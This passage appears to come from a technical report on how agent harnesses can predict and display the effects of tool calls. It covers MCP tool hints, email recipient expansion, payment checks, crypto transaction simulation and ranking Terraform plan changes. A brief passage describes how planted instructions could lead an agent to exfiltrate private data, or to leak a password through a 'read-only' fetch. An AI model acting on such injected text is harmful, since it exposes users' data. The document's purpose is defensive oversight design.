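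Su and colleagues also compared predicting disruptions with checking for them. An agent lost 0.25 points for each service it left broken and 0.05 for each preventive fix. Plans based on the graph scored 0.685, and plans based on the model's predictions scored 0.757. Checking every dependent service scored 0.826 with a 0.01-point deduction per check, but the advantage shrank when that deduction doubled. A trial run of the whole system scored 0.823. Running the trial only when it seemed worthwhile based on the predictions gave the same score with a fifth of the resources used on trials. So where a harness can run the dependent services' tests with few resources, it should do that instead of relying on a prediction.

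Vendors' accuracy figures for blast-radius tools are unsupported claims unless the vendor also reports how many broken services the tool missed and how many false alarms it raised, for changes made in practice. The number of misses means little without the number of false alarms, because a tool that lists every service never misses one.

### Wording the estimate

The approval prompt should use "could affect" for the services on the list, and state what the estimate is based on. For the database restart, it might read:

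"Restarting this database could affect orders, checkout and search, which receive about 1,500 customer requests a second. Orders and checkout will likely fail until it is running again. Search will probably keep working from its cache. This estimate is based on request traces from the last 14 days, which cover one request in 10,000. I did not check monthly jobs or customers' own systems."

Shortening the prompt to "Disrupts 580 requests a second" would present an average as a fact and hide the small chance of losing search. If the failure probabilities are guesses, the prompt should label them as guesses or leave them out. If the algorithm finds no dependent services, the prompt should read "No dependent services found in 14 days of traces", not "No impact".

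## Side effects declared by the tools themselves

A harness has less to work out if a tool's author declares in advance what the tool can do. In the Model Context Protocol, a program called a server offers tools to agents and runs them on request. The server lists each tool's name, description and accepted arguments, along with up to four true-or-false labels called hints if the author has added them. The harness has these hints before the agent proposes any action.

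### The four hints

The Model Context Protocol has had these hints since March 2025. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog, suggests the behaviours in the last column.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a harness can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval prompt |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True | Show a warning first |
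| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems, such as websites | True | Treat the output as untrusted |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are the worst-case values, so a tool without hints counts as one that may delete things and reach the internet.

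The definitions are narrower than they sound. A tool that sends an email or pays an invoice adds something rather than deleting anything, so an honest author could mark it as non-destructive, even though nobody can take back a sent email.

Read-only tools can also do harm. An author could reasonably mark a tool that fetches web pages as read-only, but an agent could put a password in the address it requests, which sends the password to whoever runs the site. If the harness skips the prompt for read-only tools, no approver sees the address. According to the blog post, the danger often comes from a combination of tools. If an agent can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out, a stranger could steal the data by writing instructions that the agent may follow. A hint on the email search tool can't show which other tools the agent has.

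### What the hints leave out of a deletion

The documentation of Nuxt, a framework for building websites, includes an example tool called `delete-user` that takes one argument, a user's ID. Its hints are read-only false, destructive true, idempotent true and open-world false.

Suppose an agent calls this tool with the ID `u_4821`. An approver could learn from the hints that the tool may delete something and doesn't contact outside systems. The hints are the same for every call, whether the account is an unused test account or belongs to the company's largest customer. A useful description would be "Permanently deletes Maria Lopez's account and the 214 documents she owns." The harness would have to find each part of that sentence elsewhere.

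| What the approver needs to know | Where the harness could find it |
|---|---|
| Whose account it is | The ID in the call, looked up in the user database |
| How much else disappears | The database's cascade rules and a count |
| Whether anyone can restore it | The tool's code or the backup policy |

A tool with the idempotent hint can still do serious harm. Deleting Maria's account twice does no more damage than deleting it once, but the first deletion may already be a disaster. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that none of the hints covers whether an effect can be undone. One website might keep deleted accounts for 30 days while another erases them at once, and both would declare the same four values.

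### Hints from servers that may be wrong or dishonest

A server can declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. When the protocol's developers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore everything an untrusted server declares about its tools, even their display titles.

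The compromise was to call every label a hint, require clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, and let each client decide how much to rely on them. The documentation for the protocol's C# toolkit, *Class ToolAnnotations*, more bluntly advises clients never to base tool-use decisions on an untrusted server's hints. In practice, according to the blog post, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. This makes the rule much weaker, because people install servers from strangers.

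A harness can safely give more weight to warnings than to reassurances. If an unknown server wrongly declares a tool destructive, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if it wrongly declares a tool read-only, the user may lose files without seeing a prompt.

A hint also doesn't restrict what a tool can do. If a harness connects a "read-only" tool to a database through an account that can delete rows, the tool can still delete them. An account with only read access would block the deletion, whatever the server declared. The protocol's developers recommend enforced limits like this, including sandboxes and network controls, wherever a user needs a guarantee.

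A trial run can expose a false hint only if the harness can run the server itself, because the harness can observe a hosted server's reply but not what the server did to produce it. In August 2026, 49.7% of the servers in the protocol's official registry were available only as hosted services, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026).

### Tools that can both read and delete

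Fixed hints work badly when a tool's effect depends on its arguments. A tool called `manage_files` might read a file when its `action` argument is "read" and delete one when it is "delete". Its author has to declare it destructive, so a harness that follows the hint asks for approval even when the agent is only reading a file. The author could split it into two tools with different hints, but a shell tool can't be split this way because its argument can be any program.

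GitHub's Sam Morrow proposed a remedy in November 2025, writing as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*. It adds a preflight check called `tools/resolve`:

1. The agent proposes a call to `manage_files` with the action "read".
2. The harness sends the server the tool's name and these arguments, without running the tool.
3. The server returns the tool's definition with hints for this particular call, such as read-only true.
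4. The harness decides whether to show a prompt.

If a server doesn't support the check, the harness uses the fixed hints, which are supposed to describe the worst case. A reviewer suggested returning the tool's whole definition so that the protocol wouldn't need a separate check for each kind of information. Later versions could then include the cost of a call or the permissions it requires. Another reviewer, who generally liked the proposal, pointed out that the definition includes the list of arguments the tool accepts, so if the returned list differed from the original, the call the agent had just prepared might no longer be valid.

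Preflight checks would mainly reduce unnecessary prompts. For a deletion, the check would still return only "destructive", without the names or number of the files. The refined hints would also come from the same server as the fixed ones, so an untrustworthy server could falsify both.

A separate proposal, SEP-1913, covers trust and data sensitivity. The experimental code that kapil8811 submitted for it in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* lets a server declare whether a tool handles medical, financial or password data, where the data goes and how severe the outcome could be. Severity is closer to what an approver needs, though a fixed rating would have the same weakness as a fixed hint.

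Neither proposal had become part of the Model Context Protocol by late 2026. In July, the protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed both as drafts, along with two others. On 28 October, the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals included neither a preflight check nor new hints. In late November, the charter still left open whether to add runtime annotations, which are hints that can change between calls.

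### Questions from the server

The Model Context Protocol already has a more direct method, called elicitation. Under the current specification, a server can respond to a tool call with a question, and the harness repeats the call with the user's answer. The server behind `delete-user` could look up the account and return the question "Delete Maria Lopez and her 214 documents?" Such a question can describe the consequences properly because the server has access to the data. The user still has to trust that the question is truthful.

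In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 server repositories from the registry and found only 19 with tools that by default ask the user before a destructive action. Those 19 repositories contained 168 such tools. If the harness can't show the question, 38 of the tools refuse to act, 30 go ahead anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation flag that the agent can set for itself.

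Some server authors leave confirmation to the harness. One server, for the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but the same study shows that many clients don't.

### Safe requests in HTTP

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request web pages, has had similar declarations since the 1990s. Every request names a method, and the HTTP standard defines some methods as safe, meaning the client isn't asking for any change. GET, which fetches a page, is safe. PUT, which replaces something, and DELETE aren't safe but are idempotent, meaning that repeating a request is intended to have the same effect as making it once, so a program can retry if the connection drops before the reply arrives. POST, which websites often use for orders and payments, is neither safe nor idempotent, so repeating it might buy the same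 thing twice.

HTTP labels each request with a method, so a program can use the same address to read a file with GET and remove it with DELETE. This avoids much of the problem with `manage_files`. But the method describes what the client is asking for, and the website's programmer has to make sure the site behaves accordingly.

In 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching linked pages in advance. It used GET requests, which are supposed to only retrieve data. But some web applications had "delete" links that worked through GET, so the accelerator deleted users' data when it followed them. The HTTP standard makes the site's owner responsible for preventing this. A harness that automatically approves every tool declared read-only similarly depends on the tool's developer having declared it correctly.

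### Kubernetes webhooks

Kubernetes can act on a program's declaration of its side effects without checking that the declaration is true. Before a cluster stores an object, it may contact admission webhooks, which are add-on programs that check or modify the object. Some also act on outside systems, such as by reserving a network address. A dry run that contacted such a webhook could reserve a real address for an object that the cluster never stores.

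Each webhook's settings include a `sideEffects` field. The current version requires the field and allows two values. "None" means the webhook has no side effects. "NoneOnDryRun" means it has some but skips them when the request is marked as a dry run. Older versions also allowed "Some" and "Unknown", and the cluster rejects any dry run that would reach a webhook with either value.

A webhook's author can still falsely declare "None", and the dry run would then have a real effect. But the author can't leave the field blank, and admitting uncertainty blocks the dry run. By contrast, the Model Context Protocol lets a tool's author omit every hint, and what happens then depends entirely on the harness.

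### How many tools have hints

About half of the tools in the registry seem to have no hints, although the figure depends on which servers one counts. Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random and tried to start each one once. The 195 that started had 2,766 tools, 58.8% of them without hints. Every server with tools had hints on all of them (72 servers) or on none (122), so hints are missing where developers don't use them at all.

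Trofimov and Novikov collected 98,291 tools from 4,838 hosted servers in July 2026. Of these, 74.0% had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and set all four hints on every one. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one hint.

Most of the tools set the destructive hint, but usually on tools also marked read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 3.1% declared a destructive operation. The protocol's own example server was a poor model until May 2026, because only one of its 18 tools had hints, as olaservo noted in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (2026).

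Hints are often missing from the tools where they matter most. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of the registry's destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 88%.

### How often the hints are wrong

The same study gives the best available estimate of false reassurance. About 5.4% of the destructive tools in its main sample declared themselves read-only or non-destructive and ran without asking the user. The figure rose to at least 10.6% when the researchers included tools that their automatic search had missed.

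Some of these hints may have been written in good faith. Yao and colleagues count sending messages and moving money as destructive, whereas the protocol's definition contrasts destructive changes with additions. Language models did most of the labelling, and two people checking labels found that the models sometimes called reversible actions, such as renaming a project, destructive. The figures also don't separate mistakes from deception.

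Descriptions may be less reliable than hints. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports that 775 of 2,214 servers (35%) had at least one tool whose description didn't match its code. This is a share of servers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5.4% of tools, but it is a good reason not to present a tool's description as fact in an approval prompt.

### What products do with the hints

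Most products ignore the destructive hint. Yao and colleagues examined the default settings of 41 open-source products, 25 applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. For ordinary tool calls, 32 had no approval step and seven asked the user for approval. In these 39 products, declaring a tool destructive changed nothing, although one of the seven, the code editor VS Code, skips the prompt for tools declared read-only.

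Codex was the only product in which the hints generally decided whether a prompt appeared. In Qwen Code, the last of the 41, a language model decides. AI agents traced the code for this comparison, and a second agent checked 20 of the results and agreed with all of them. The 41 don't include closed-source products such as Claude Code and Cursor.

Some products use the hints, but as of March 2026, no client showed them in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them, according to the protocol's blog. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

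Harnesses could follow the protocol's cautious defaults and show an approval prompt unless a tool is declared read-only or non-destructive. Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their main sample with each of the 25 applications. With the applications' current defaults, the tool would run without enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. Under the cautious rule, this would fall to 5.4%, the share of these tools falsely declared read-only or non-destructive.

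This would add many approval prompts. The researchers' automatic search had also flagged some tools that turned out not to be destructive. For these, the share of pairs in which the user has to approve the call would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Server authors could remove many of those prompts by adding accurate hints to their harmless tools, but they have little reason to do so when a harness never prompts the user.

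## Showing recipients and amounts before sending or paying

A harness can't preview an email or payment by carrying it out and then undoing it, but the agent's call often contains enough information to work out the direct effect exactly. The harness has to look up who an address belongs to, or which payee and amount a reference number stands for.

### How one address becomes 438

In an invented example, a user at a company called Acme asks an agent to send the draft price list to the sales team. The agent proposes an email to `sales-all@acme.example`, with a copy to Ana. To find out who would receive it, the harness can do the following:

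1. Collect every address in the To, Cc and Bcc fields.
2. Replace each group with its members, and do the same for any groups inside it. Skip groups it has already expanded, since two groups can contain each other.
3. Convert alternative addresses to the mailbox they lead to, and remove duplicates.
4. Mark every address whose domain, the part after the @, doesn't belong to the organisation.
5. Count the addresses.

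Besides individual members, `sales-all` contains three other groups:

| Source | Addresses | Outside Acme |
|---|---|---|
| Individual members of `sales-all` | 38 | 0 |
| `europe-sales` | 164 | 4 |
| `us-sales` | 210 | 0 |
| `resellers` | 57 | 57 |
| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicates | −32 | 0 |
| Total | 438 | 61 |

The duplicates are 31 managers who belong to both regional groups, and Ana, who is already in `europe-sales`. The prompt could read: "Sends the draft price list to 438 addresses. 61 are outside Acme, including 57 resellers." Someone who had forgotten the resellers were on the list would probably stop before sending.

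The prompt should count addresses rather than people, because the agent can't always tell who will receive a message. A reseller's address may be a mailing list that only the reseller can expand, and a recipient may automatically forward every message to a private account. Some organisations also hide a group's members from ordinary users. In that case, as with permission changes, the prompt should name the group and list its size as unknown.

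The domain test wrongly counts a contractor with an Acme account as internal, and colleagues at a subsidiary as external if nobody has added the subsidiary's domain to the list.

### Warnings in Outlook and Gmail

Outlook already does part of this for people who write their own emails. As someone composes a message, Outlook gets MailTips from the mail server, which are short notices about possible problems with the message. Microsoft's *MailTips in Exchange Online* describes one that appears when a recipient group has more than 25 members and another that appears when a message would leave the organisation. If a group has external members, the second tip shows how many.

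The external-recipient tip is off by default. With the standard settings, someone writing to `sales-all` would learn that the group is large, but not that 61 of the addresses are outside the company.

The group's size may also be out of date, because the server reads it from stored data instead of counting the members each time. Office 365 for IT Pros' *MailTips* (2020) says that a background process checks the groups periodically, and warns readers not to expect complete accuracy. If an administrator added the resellers this morning, the tip might still show yesterday's number. For some groups whose membership is worked out from rules, the server omits the tip if expanding the group would take more than 150 lookups. It also doesn't check for external recipients when the group belongs to certain outside domains.

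Gmail marks external addresses with a coloured border or an image and shows a banner above the message. Google turns these warnings on by default for work and school accounts but doesn't offer them for personal ones. Gmail shows no warning if the external recipient is in the organisation's directory or the user's contacts. *Gmail unintended external reply warnings* (2017), Google's launch announcement, says that dismissing the warning also switched it off for that recipient.

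These exceptions avoid many pointless warnings, but they also remove the warning for familiar outsiders, who are easy to choose by mistake. Someone writing to a colleague called Ben may pick a Ben at a customer's company from the suggestions, and Gmail won't warn them if that Ben is a saved contact. A harness shouldn't copy the exception for saved contacts, since an agent may well take its addresses from them.

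A harness that sends email through an API can't rely on either product to warn the user, because the warnings appear in the window where a person writes the message. The harness has to look up the recipients itself and put the result in the approval prompt.

### Emails to the wrong person

Misdirected emails account for many of the data incidents reported to regulators, which suggests that showing recipients before sending is worthwhile. They were the most common type of data security incident reported to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office in the last quarter of 2024, at 21% of the total, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, received 527 notifications of data breaches in the first half of 2024. Its *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024* (2024) attributes 30% of them to human error. Of those errors,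 38% were emails that sent personal information to the wrong recipient, which is about 60 notifications, or 11% of the total.

These are shares of reported incidents, so they don't show how often people misaddress emails. The ICO's *Incidents reported to us and what you can do to stay secure* says its data covers only incidents that someone discovered and reported. It assigns each incident to a single category, even when several things went wrong.

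Another 10% of the human errors in the Australian report were failures to use Bcc, which hides recipients from each other. If an agent put 300 patients' addresses in the To field, the number of recipients could be right, but every patient would see the other 299 addresses. The prompt should therefore include a sentence like "All 300 recipients will see each other's addresses."

When a message has only one recipient, a count doesn't show whether it is going to the right person. The prompt should give the recipient's name, organisation and perhaps the date of the last message, as in "Ben Carter at Northwind, a customer you last emailed in March". An approver who expected Ben from finance could then spot the mistake.

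Software can also look for recipients who don't seem to belong on an email. In 2007, Vitor Carvalho and William Cohen added a simulated wrong recipient to real emails from the energy company Enron. They trained a program to find that recipient based on the wording of past messages and which recipients usually appear together. It picked out the wrong recipient in almost 82% of the test cases.

That result doesn't show how many false alarms the program would raise on ordinary, correctly addressed mail. Suppose one message in 1,000 has a wrong recipient, and a detector flags 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Among 10,000 messages, it would flag about eight of the ten mistakes and 200 correct messages, so only about one warning in 25 would be right. A harness could still use such a detector to decide which recipient to show first in a prompt it displays anyway, which would add very little work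 for the approver.

### Showing Facebook users their audience

The best-known test of showing people their audience was a six-week field trial with 28 Facebook users, published in 2014. Researchers made two changes to Facebook's web page. One reminded users, before they published a post, who could see it, and the other delayed publication.

1Cademy's *Privacy Nudges for Social Media* describes the design of an earlier three-week pilot with 21 users that tried similar ideas. One version of its browser plug-in showed profile pictures of people who might see the post, with a line of text about who else could see it. Another version gave users ten seconds to edit or cancel the post. A third added a warning that other people might find the post negative.

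The six-week trial examined how people used the new features, what they posted and what they thought of the features. It found that audience reminders can prevent unintended disclosures without much burden. The delay was more divisive, since people could find it both useful and annoying. Some participants found the changes helpful, while others found them unnecessary or too intrusive.

With 28 people, the trial is too small to reliably estimate how many mistakes such reminders prevent. *Not all my friends are friends* (Ghosh, 2021) used a similar approach for posts that reveal the user's location, in a six-week study with 35 participants. Ghosh reports that the reminders helped close the gap between the audience people intended and the one that could see their posts, but this study is also small.

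For approval prompts, the difference between the two changes is probably more useful than the size of either effect. A reminder about the audience gives people a fact they may not have had, while a delay only gives them time. But the Facebook users wrote their own posts, so they already knew what the posts contained. Someone approving an agent's email needs to see the text and attachments as well as the recipients, and the harness may need to check whether the agent built an attachment from restricted data.

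### What a payment prompt should contain

For the call `pay_invoice(id="INV-2041")`, suppose the company has €9,600 in its account and has already scheduled €2,600 of other payments.

| Fact | What the prompt could show |
|---|---|
| Payee | Northfield Print Ltd, account ending 4410, never paid before |
| Amount | €4,800 |
| Fee | €15 |
| Balance afterwards | €2,185, after the other scheduled payments |
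| Repetition | One payment; no earlier payment found for this invoice |

The balance is €9,600 − €2,600 − €4,800 − €15 = €2,185. Without the €2,600 in scheduled payments, it would appear as €4,785, and someone might approve a second invoice that the company can't afford. Even €2,185 may be too high, because card purchases can take days to reach the account.

"Repetition" covers two risks. The payment may recur, in which case the prompt should also give the yearly cost, such as €240 for a subscription of €20 a month. Or the agent may be repeating a payment because it never received the bank's reply to the first one, so the harness should look for a recent payment with the same payee, amount and invoice number before it shows the prompt.

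Fees and exchange rates aren't always known in advance. On an international transfer, banks along the way may deduct their own charges, so the payee receives less than the payer sent. The prompt should then show the exact amount that leaves the account and label the amount that arrives as an estimate.

### Confirmation of Payee

A harness can show the name of the intended payee, but a bank transfer goes to an account number, and the account may belong to someone else. Under the UK's Confirmation of Payee service, when a payer enters a name and account details, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name matches the account. The result can be a match, a close match, no match or that the check wasn't possible.

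The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees UK payment systems, ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the check in 2019, and most of their accounts had it by July 2020. The regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) examines the results, using the banks' quarterly data from the third quarter of 2019 to the end of 2020. The share of payments that went astray because of a wrong account number or sort code (the number that identifies a bank branch) began to fall in early 2020, when the first banks introduced the check. It fell further as more banks joined, and levelled off at the end of the year.

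The check probably helped, given the timing. However, the banks joined gradually, so there was no clear "before" and "after" to compare, and the text of the report gives no percentage for the fall. Payments of this kind made up only about a quarter of all misdirected payments in late 2020.

The regulator gives several reasons why the errors didn't disappear. Checks weren't possible in around 10–15% of cases, and some customers paid despite a warning that the name didn't match. Banks also ran the check only when a customer added a payee or changed a payee's details, so they never checked payees saved before the service began.

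That last limit especially affects agents. An agent might add a payee in one call and pay it in another, so the warning would appear after the first call and the approval prompt after the second. The harness should save the result of the check and repeat it in the payment prompt.

The evidence on fraud is weaker. Scams in which a criminal persuades someone to send money rose throughout 2020 at the banks the regulator had ordered to introduce the check. Between the third and fourth quarters, fewer of these scams went to accounts at firms that offered the check and more went to accounts at firms that didn't. This suggests that criminals avoided the check, but moving a scam to another bank doesn't prevent it. The regulator believes that scams would have risen further without the check, but acknowledges that the pandemic and other changes make this hard to estimate. The Payment Systems Regulator's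 *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) still reported only "some evidence" of an effect on scams.

Some criminals also learned to explain the warning away by telling victims that the bank had opened a new "safe" account for them and that its name couldn't match yet. Others directed victims to accounts whose names matched, since the check shows only who owns an account, not whether that person is owed money.

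A forged invoice could fool an agent that copies both the name and the account number from it, because the bank may correctly report that they match. The harness should therefore take the name from the company's own supplier records and the account number from the payment call. If the invoice is in the name of "Northfield Print Ltd" but the account belongs to "N Print Services", the bank can then report the difference.

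The regulator later ordered about 400 more firms to offer the service. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, the service now covers over 99% of payments made through Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, and banks run more than two million checks a day. These figures measure how widely banks use the check, but not how many errors it prevents.

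Recent falls in fraud don't settle the question either. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But it evaluated the duty to reimburse victims, which began that month, and the publication of banks' fraud figures. The deadline for most of the 400 firms to introduce name checks was also in October 2024, so the effects would be hard to separate.

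### Simulated transactions in cryptocurrency wallets

Cryptocurrency payments are harder to read than bank transfers, because many of them run a program. On Ethereum, one of the largest networks, such programs are called smart contracts. A user's wallet, the software that signs transactions, sends a contract its instructions as encoded data. The start of one instruction looks like this:

```
0x095ea7b3000000000000000000000000...
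```

The first part of the transaction data, `095ea7b3`, stands for `approve`, which lets another account spend the user's tokens. The rest gives that account's address and the spending limit. Few people could work this out from the data, so many wallets simulate the transaction and show the changes in the user's balances.

To preview a transaction, a server runs it on a copy of the network's current state without publishing it, then compares the balances before and after. For a trade, the wallet might show "−1 ETH, +2,970 USDC". ETH is Ethereum's own currency, and USDC is a token meant to be worth one dollar.

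A wallet that shows only balance changes can hide the most dangerous transactions. An `approve` instruction lets another account spend the user's tokens up to a limit. The instruction itself moves no tokens, so the simulation would show no change apart from the network fee. But if the limit is very high, the other account can later take all the user's tokens of that type. The wallet therefore also has to list new spending rights, for example "Lets this website take all your USDC at any time".

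The result can also differ when the transaction runs, because other people's transactions may come first. Many exchanges on Ethereum use a pool of two currencies and set the price with a formula. If the pool holds *x* ETH and *y* USDC, someone who sells *d* ETH receives this much USDC, ignoring fees:

*received* = *y* × *d* / (*x* + *d*)

With 100 ETH and 300,000 USDC in the pool, selling 1 ETH brings 2,970 USDC. If someone else sells 5 ETH first, the pool holds 105 ETH and about 285,714 USDC, and the same sale brings only 2,695 USDC. The user receives 9% less than the simulation showed, even though the simulation was correct when it ran.

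Exchanges deal with this by letting the user set a minimum amount to receive. If the minimum is 2,940 USDC and the trade would return less, the contract cancels it and the user loses only the network fee. The contract checks the amount and makes the trade in a single step, as in a conditional database write. An agent's approval prompt should show this minimum instead of the simulated amount: "Sells 1 ETH for at least 2,940 USDC, or cancels."

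Attackers can exploit the delay between simulation and signing. In January 2025, the security company Scam Sniffer described a website that offered users a small payment. The simulation showed that they would gain a tiny amount of ETH, but the attackers changed the contract's state before the user signed, so that the same transaction emptied the wallet. One victim signed about 30 seconds after the change and lost 143 ETH, worth roughly $460,000.

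Some contracts can also detect a simulation. In 2023, the wallet company ZenGo reported that several products ran simulations with unrealistic values, such as a blank address for whoever adds the next block of transactions. A contract could check for the blank address and run harmless code only when it found one. Wallet makers can fix this by using realistic values.

Repeating the simulation just before signing would catch a change like the one Scam Sniffer described, but not one that happens after the signature. Limits within the transaction itself offer better protection, such as a minimum amount the user must receive from a trade. A user can also send the transaction through a contract that checks the final balances and cancels everything if they are lower than the approved amounts. Ordinary wallets can't add such a check to every transaction, so a prompt that shows simulated balances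 should describe them as expected rather than guaranteed.

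## Summarising and ranking many predicted changes

An approver can study a plan that replaces one database, but few people will read 240 entries with the same care. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to add a cost-centre tag, an accounting label, to everything an online shop runs in the cloud. The agent edits a shared Terraform module and upgrades it to a newer version at the same time. The plan ends with "1 to add, 238 to change, 2 to destroy", and contains these changes:

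- 231 updates add the same tag to a resource.
- Five updates list only values that Terraform can't predict yet.
- One update shortens the time the shop keeps its logs from 90 days to 7.
- One update closes a firewall port that an engineer opened by hand.
- One deletion removes an old test server.
- One replacement deletes and recreates the orders database, because the module's new version turns on encryption.

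Real plans can contain similar surprises. IBM's *Preventing Massive Re‑Creates Caused by for_each Key Drift in AzureRM VM Modules* describes a routine change, such as updating tags, that produces a plan to destroy and recreate many virtual machines and disks.

A harness can make such a plan readable by removing the noise, grouping identical changes, ranking what is left, and linking each line of the summary to its details.

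### Removing noise

Noise is anything in a preview that adds length without describing a real effect. Unknown values, which the platform determines only during the apply stage, often turn out to be noise. In the forum thread *Best practices for handling "known after apply" plan verbosity in TPF resources*, developers moving a provider for MongoDB's hosted database to HashiCorp's newer development kit compare two plans that each set a single expiry date. The old kit's plan shows the date and little else, while the new kit's plan has more than 40 lines that end in "(known after apply)".

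The new kit marks a value as unknown if the user hasn't set it and something else about the resource is changing. Developers can override this with a rule called `UseStateForUnknown`, which copies the old value into the plan. HashiCorp recommends the rule for values known not to change. The developers asked for a way to hide the extra lines without touching the plan. A reply explained that this isn't possible because Terraform prints the provider's planned changes, so hiding a value means changing the plan.

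The 40 lines included the database's version, its encryption provider and whether it was paused. If a developer applied the rule to one of these and the value then changed, the plan would not have shown the approver that change. In *Is there a way to avoid produced inconsistent result after apply?*, shiyuhang0 describes this happening with a setting called `cluster_status`. The plan kept the old status, but the update changed it, so Terraform reported an error. Other resources that refer to such a value can also fail, because their plans used the old one.

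A harness should therefore leave the plan alone and filter only its own summary. It can omit unknown values that are on a short list checked by people, such as a "last modified" time, and mention all the others. Suppose each of the 231 tag updates also lists its "last modified" time as unknown. The harness has to drop these times before grouping the updates, because the old times differ and would keep the entries from matching. The five updates with other unknown values stay in the summary because they may be real changes.

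### Grouping identical changes

A safe rule is to group two changes only if they have the same action, setting, old value and new value. Comparing old values separates resources that have no cost-centre tag from those whose existing value, "finance", would be overwritten. The harness can then truthfully write "Adds the tag cost-centre=retail to 231 resources" for the first group.

Identical edits can still have different effects. Suppose an access policy lets contractors stop any server with the "retail" tag. Adding that tag to a storage folder is trivial, but adding it to the payment server is serious because contractors could then stop that server. The harness should look for permission rules that refer to the tag and list the affected servers separately.

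In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), developers who sketched their ideal review screens suggested a looser kind of group, a "chunk" of related changes across several files. Chunks probably make it easier to see what a change is for. But someone has to decide which changes belong together, and they could put the database replacement in a chunk called "tagging".

### Ranking by expected harm

A simple ranking rule multiplies three estimates:

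*expected harm* = *likelihood of harm* × *extent* × *difficulty of reversal*

In the table, extent runs from 1 to 100 and difficulty of reversal from 1 (a quick edit) to 10 (impossible). The scores are invented.

| Change | Likelihood | Extent | Reversal | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the orders database | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 900 |
| Keep logs for 7 days, not 90 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
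| Close the firewall port | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Five updates with unknown values | 0.05 each | 10 | 1 | 2.5 in total |
| Delete the test server | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Add 231 tags | 0.001 each | 1 | 1 | 0.231 in total |

The order determines whether the approver is likely to notice the database. If 150 of the other resources come before it alphabetically, an alphabetical list would put it 151st.

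| Order | Position of the database replacement |
|---|---|
| File or resource name, without grouping | 151st of 240 |
| Count, largest group first | Between third and sixth of six |
| Expected harm | First of six |

Sorting the groups by count, largest first, is the worst way to use them because it puts the most routine change at the top. Putting the smallest groups first is a reasonable fallback, since it would place the database among the top four without any scores. The developers in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* had a similar idea of treating changes to rarely edited files as riskier.

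*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also argues for focusing on consequential changes that are hard to reverse, but adds cases of high uncertainty. By that standard, the five unpredictable updates may deserve a higher rank than their score gives them.

The scores look more precise than they are. If difficulty of reversal ran from 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 10, the log change would score 9 and fall below the firewall change, though the database would still come first, with 270. The rule is more reliable for finding an extreme case than for ordering the middle of the list.

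Asking a model for the scores doesn't solve this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested how consistently models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two models scored 0.177 without written criteria, and a different pair scored 0.662 with criteria on a different set of details. The criteria may not explain the whole difference, because the models and details also changed, but the results suggest that a harness should define what "extent 20" means before asking a model for a number.

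A team can also test its weights against human judgement. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* for a different score, which measures how well a pull request's written description matches its proposed code changes. The score combines three signals with hand-picked weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. On 600 pull requests that people had labelled, it caught only 55% of the clearly mismatched descriptions.

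Multiplication also means that one bad estimate can put a disastrous change low in the ranking. If a model estimated the likelihood of harm from the database replacement at 0.0001, the replacement would score 0.1 and drop to last place. The harness should always show permanent deletions of data at the top, whatever their score.

Small changes can also be serious together. Suppose a plan deletes three servers, each holding one of the three copies of a database. Deleting any one server loses no data, so each deletion gets a low score, and the scores add up to a low total. But the three deletions together destroy the data. To catch this, the harness has to examine the state after all the changes, for example by checking that at least one copy remains. It can check only for dangers that someone has thought of. A plan with 240 changes contains 28,680 pairs, and even checking every pair would miss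 the data loss, because deleting any two of the servers still leaves one copy.

### From the summary to the details

For the example, the summary could look like this:

```
240 changes
1. Deletes the live orders database and every order in it,
   then creates an empty one.
2. Deletes all logs more than 7 days old (now kept for 90 days).
3. Closes a firewall port that someone opened by hand.
4. Updates 5 resources in ways Terraform can't predict yet.
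5. Deletes the test server "old-test".
6. Adds the tag cost-centre=retail to 231 resources.
```

Each line should expand into a list of the resources it covers, and each resource should expand into its exact entry in the plan, with nothing filtered out. The developers in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* proposed much the same path for code, from an overview to a file, then to a snippet.

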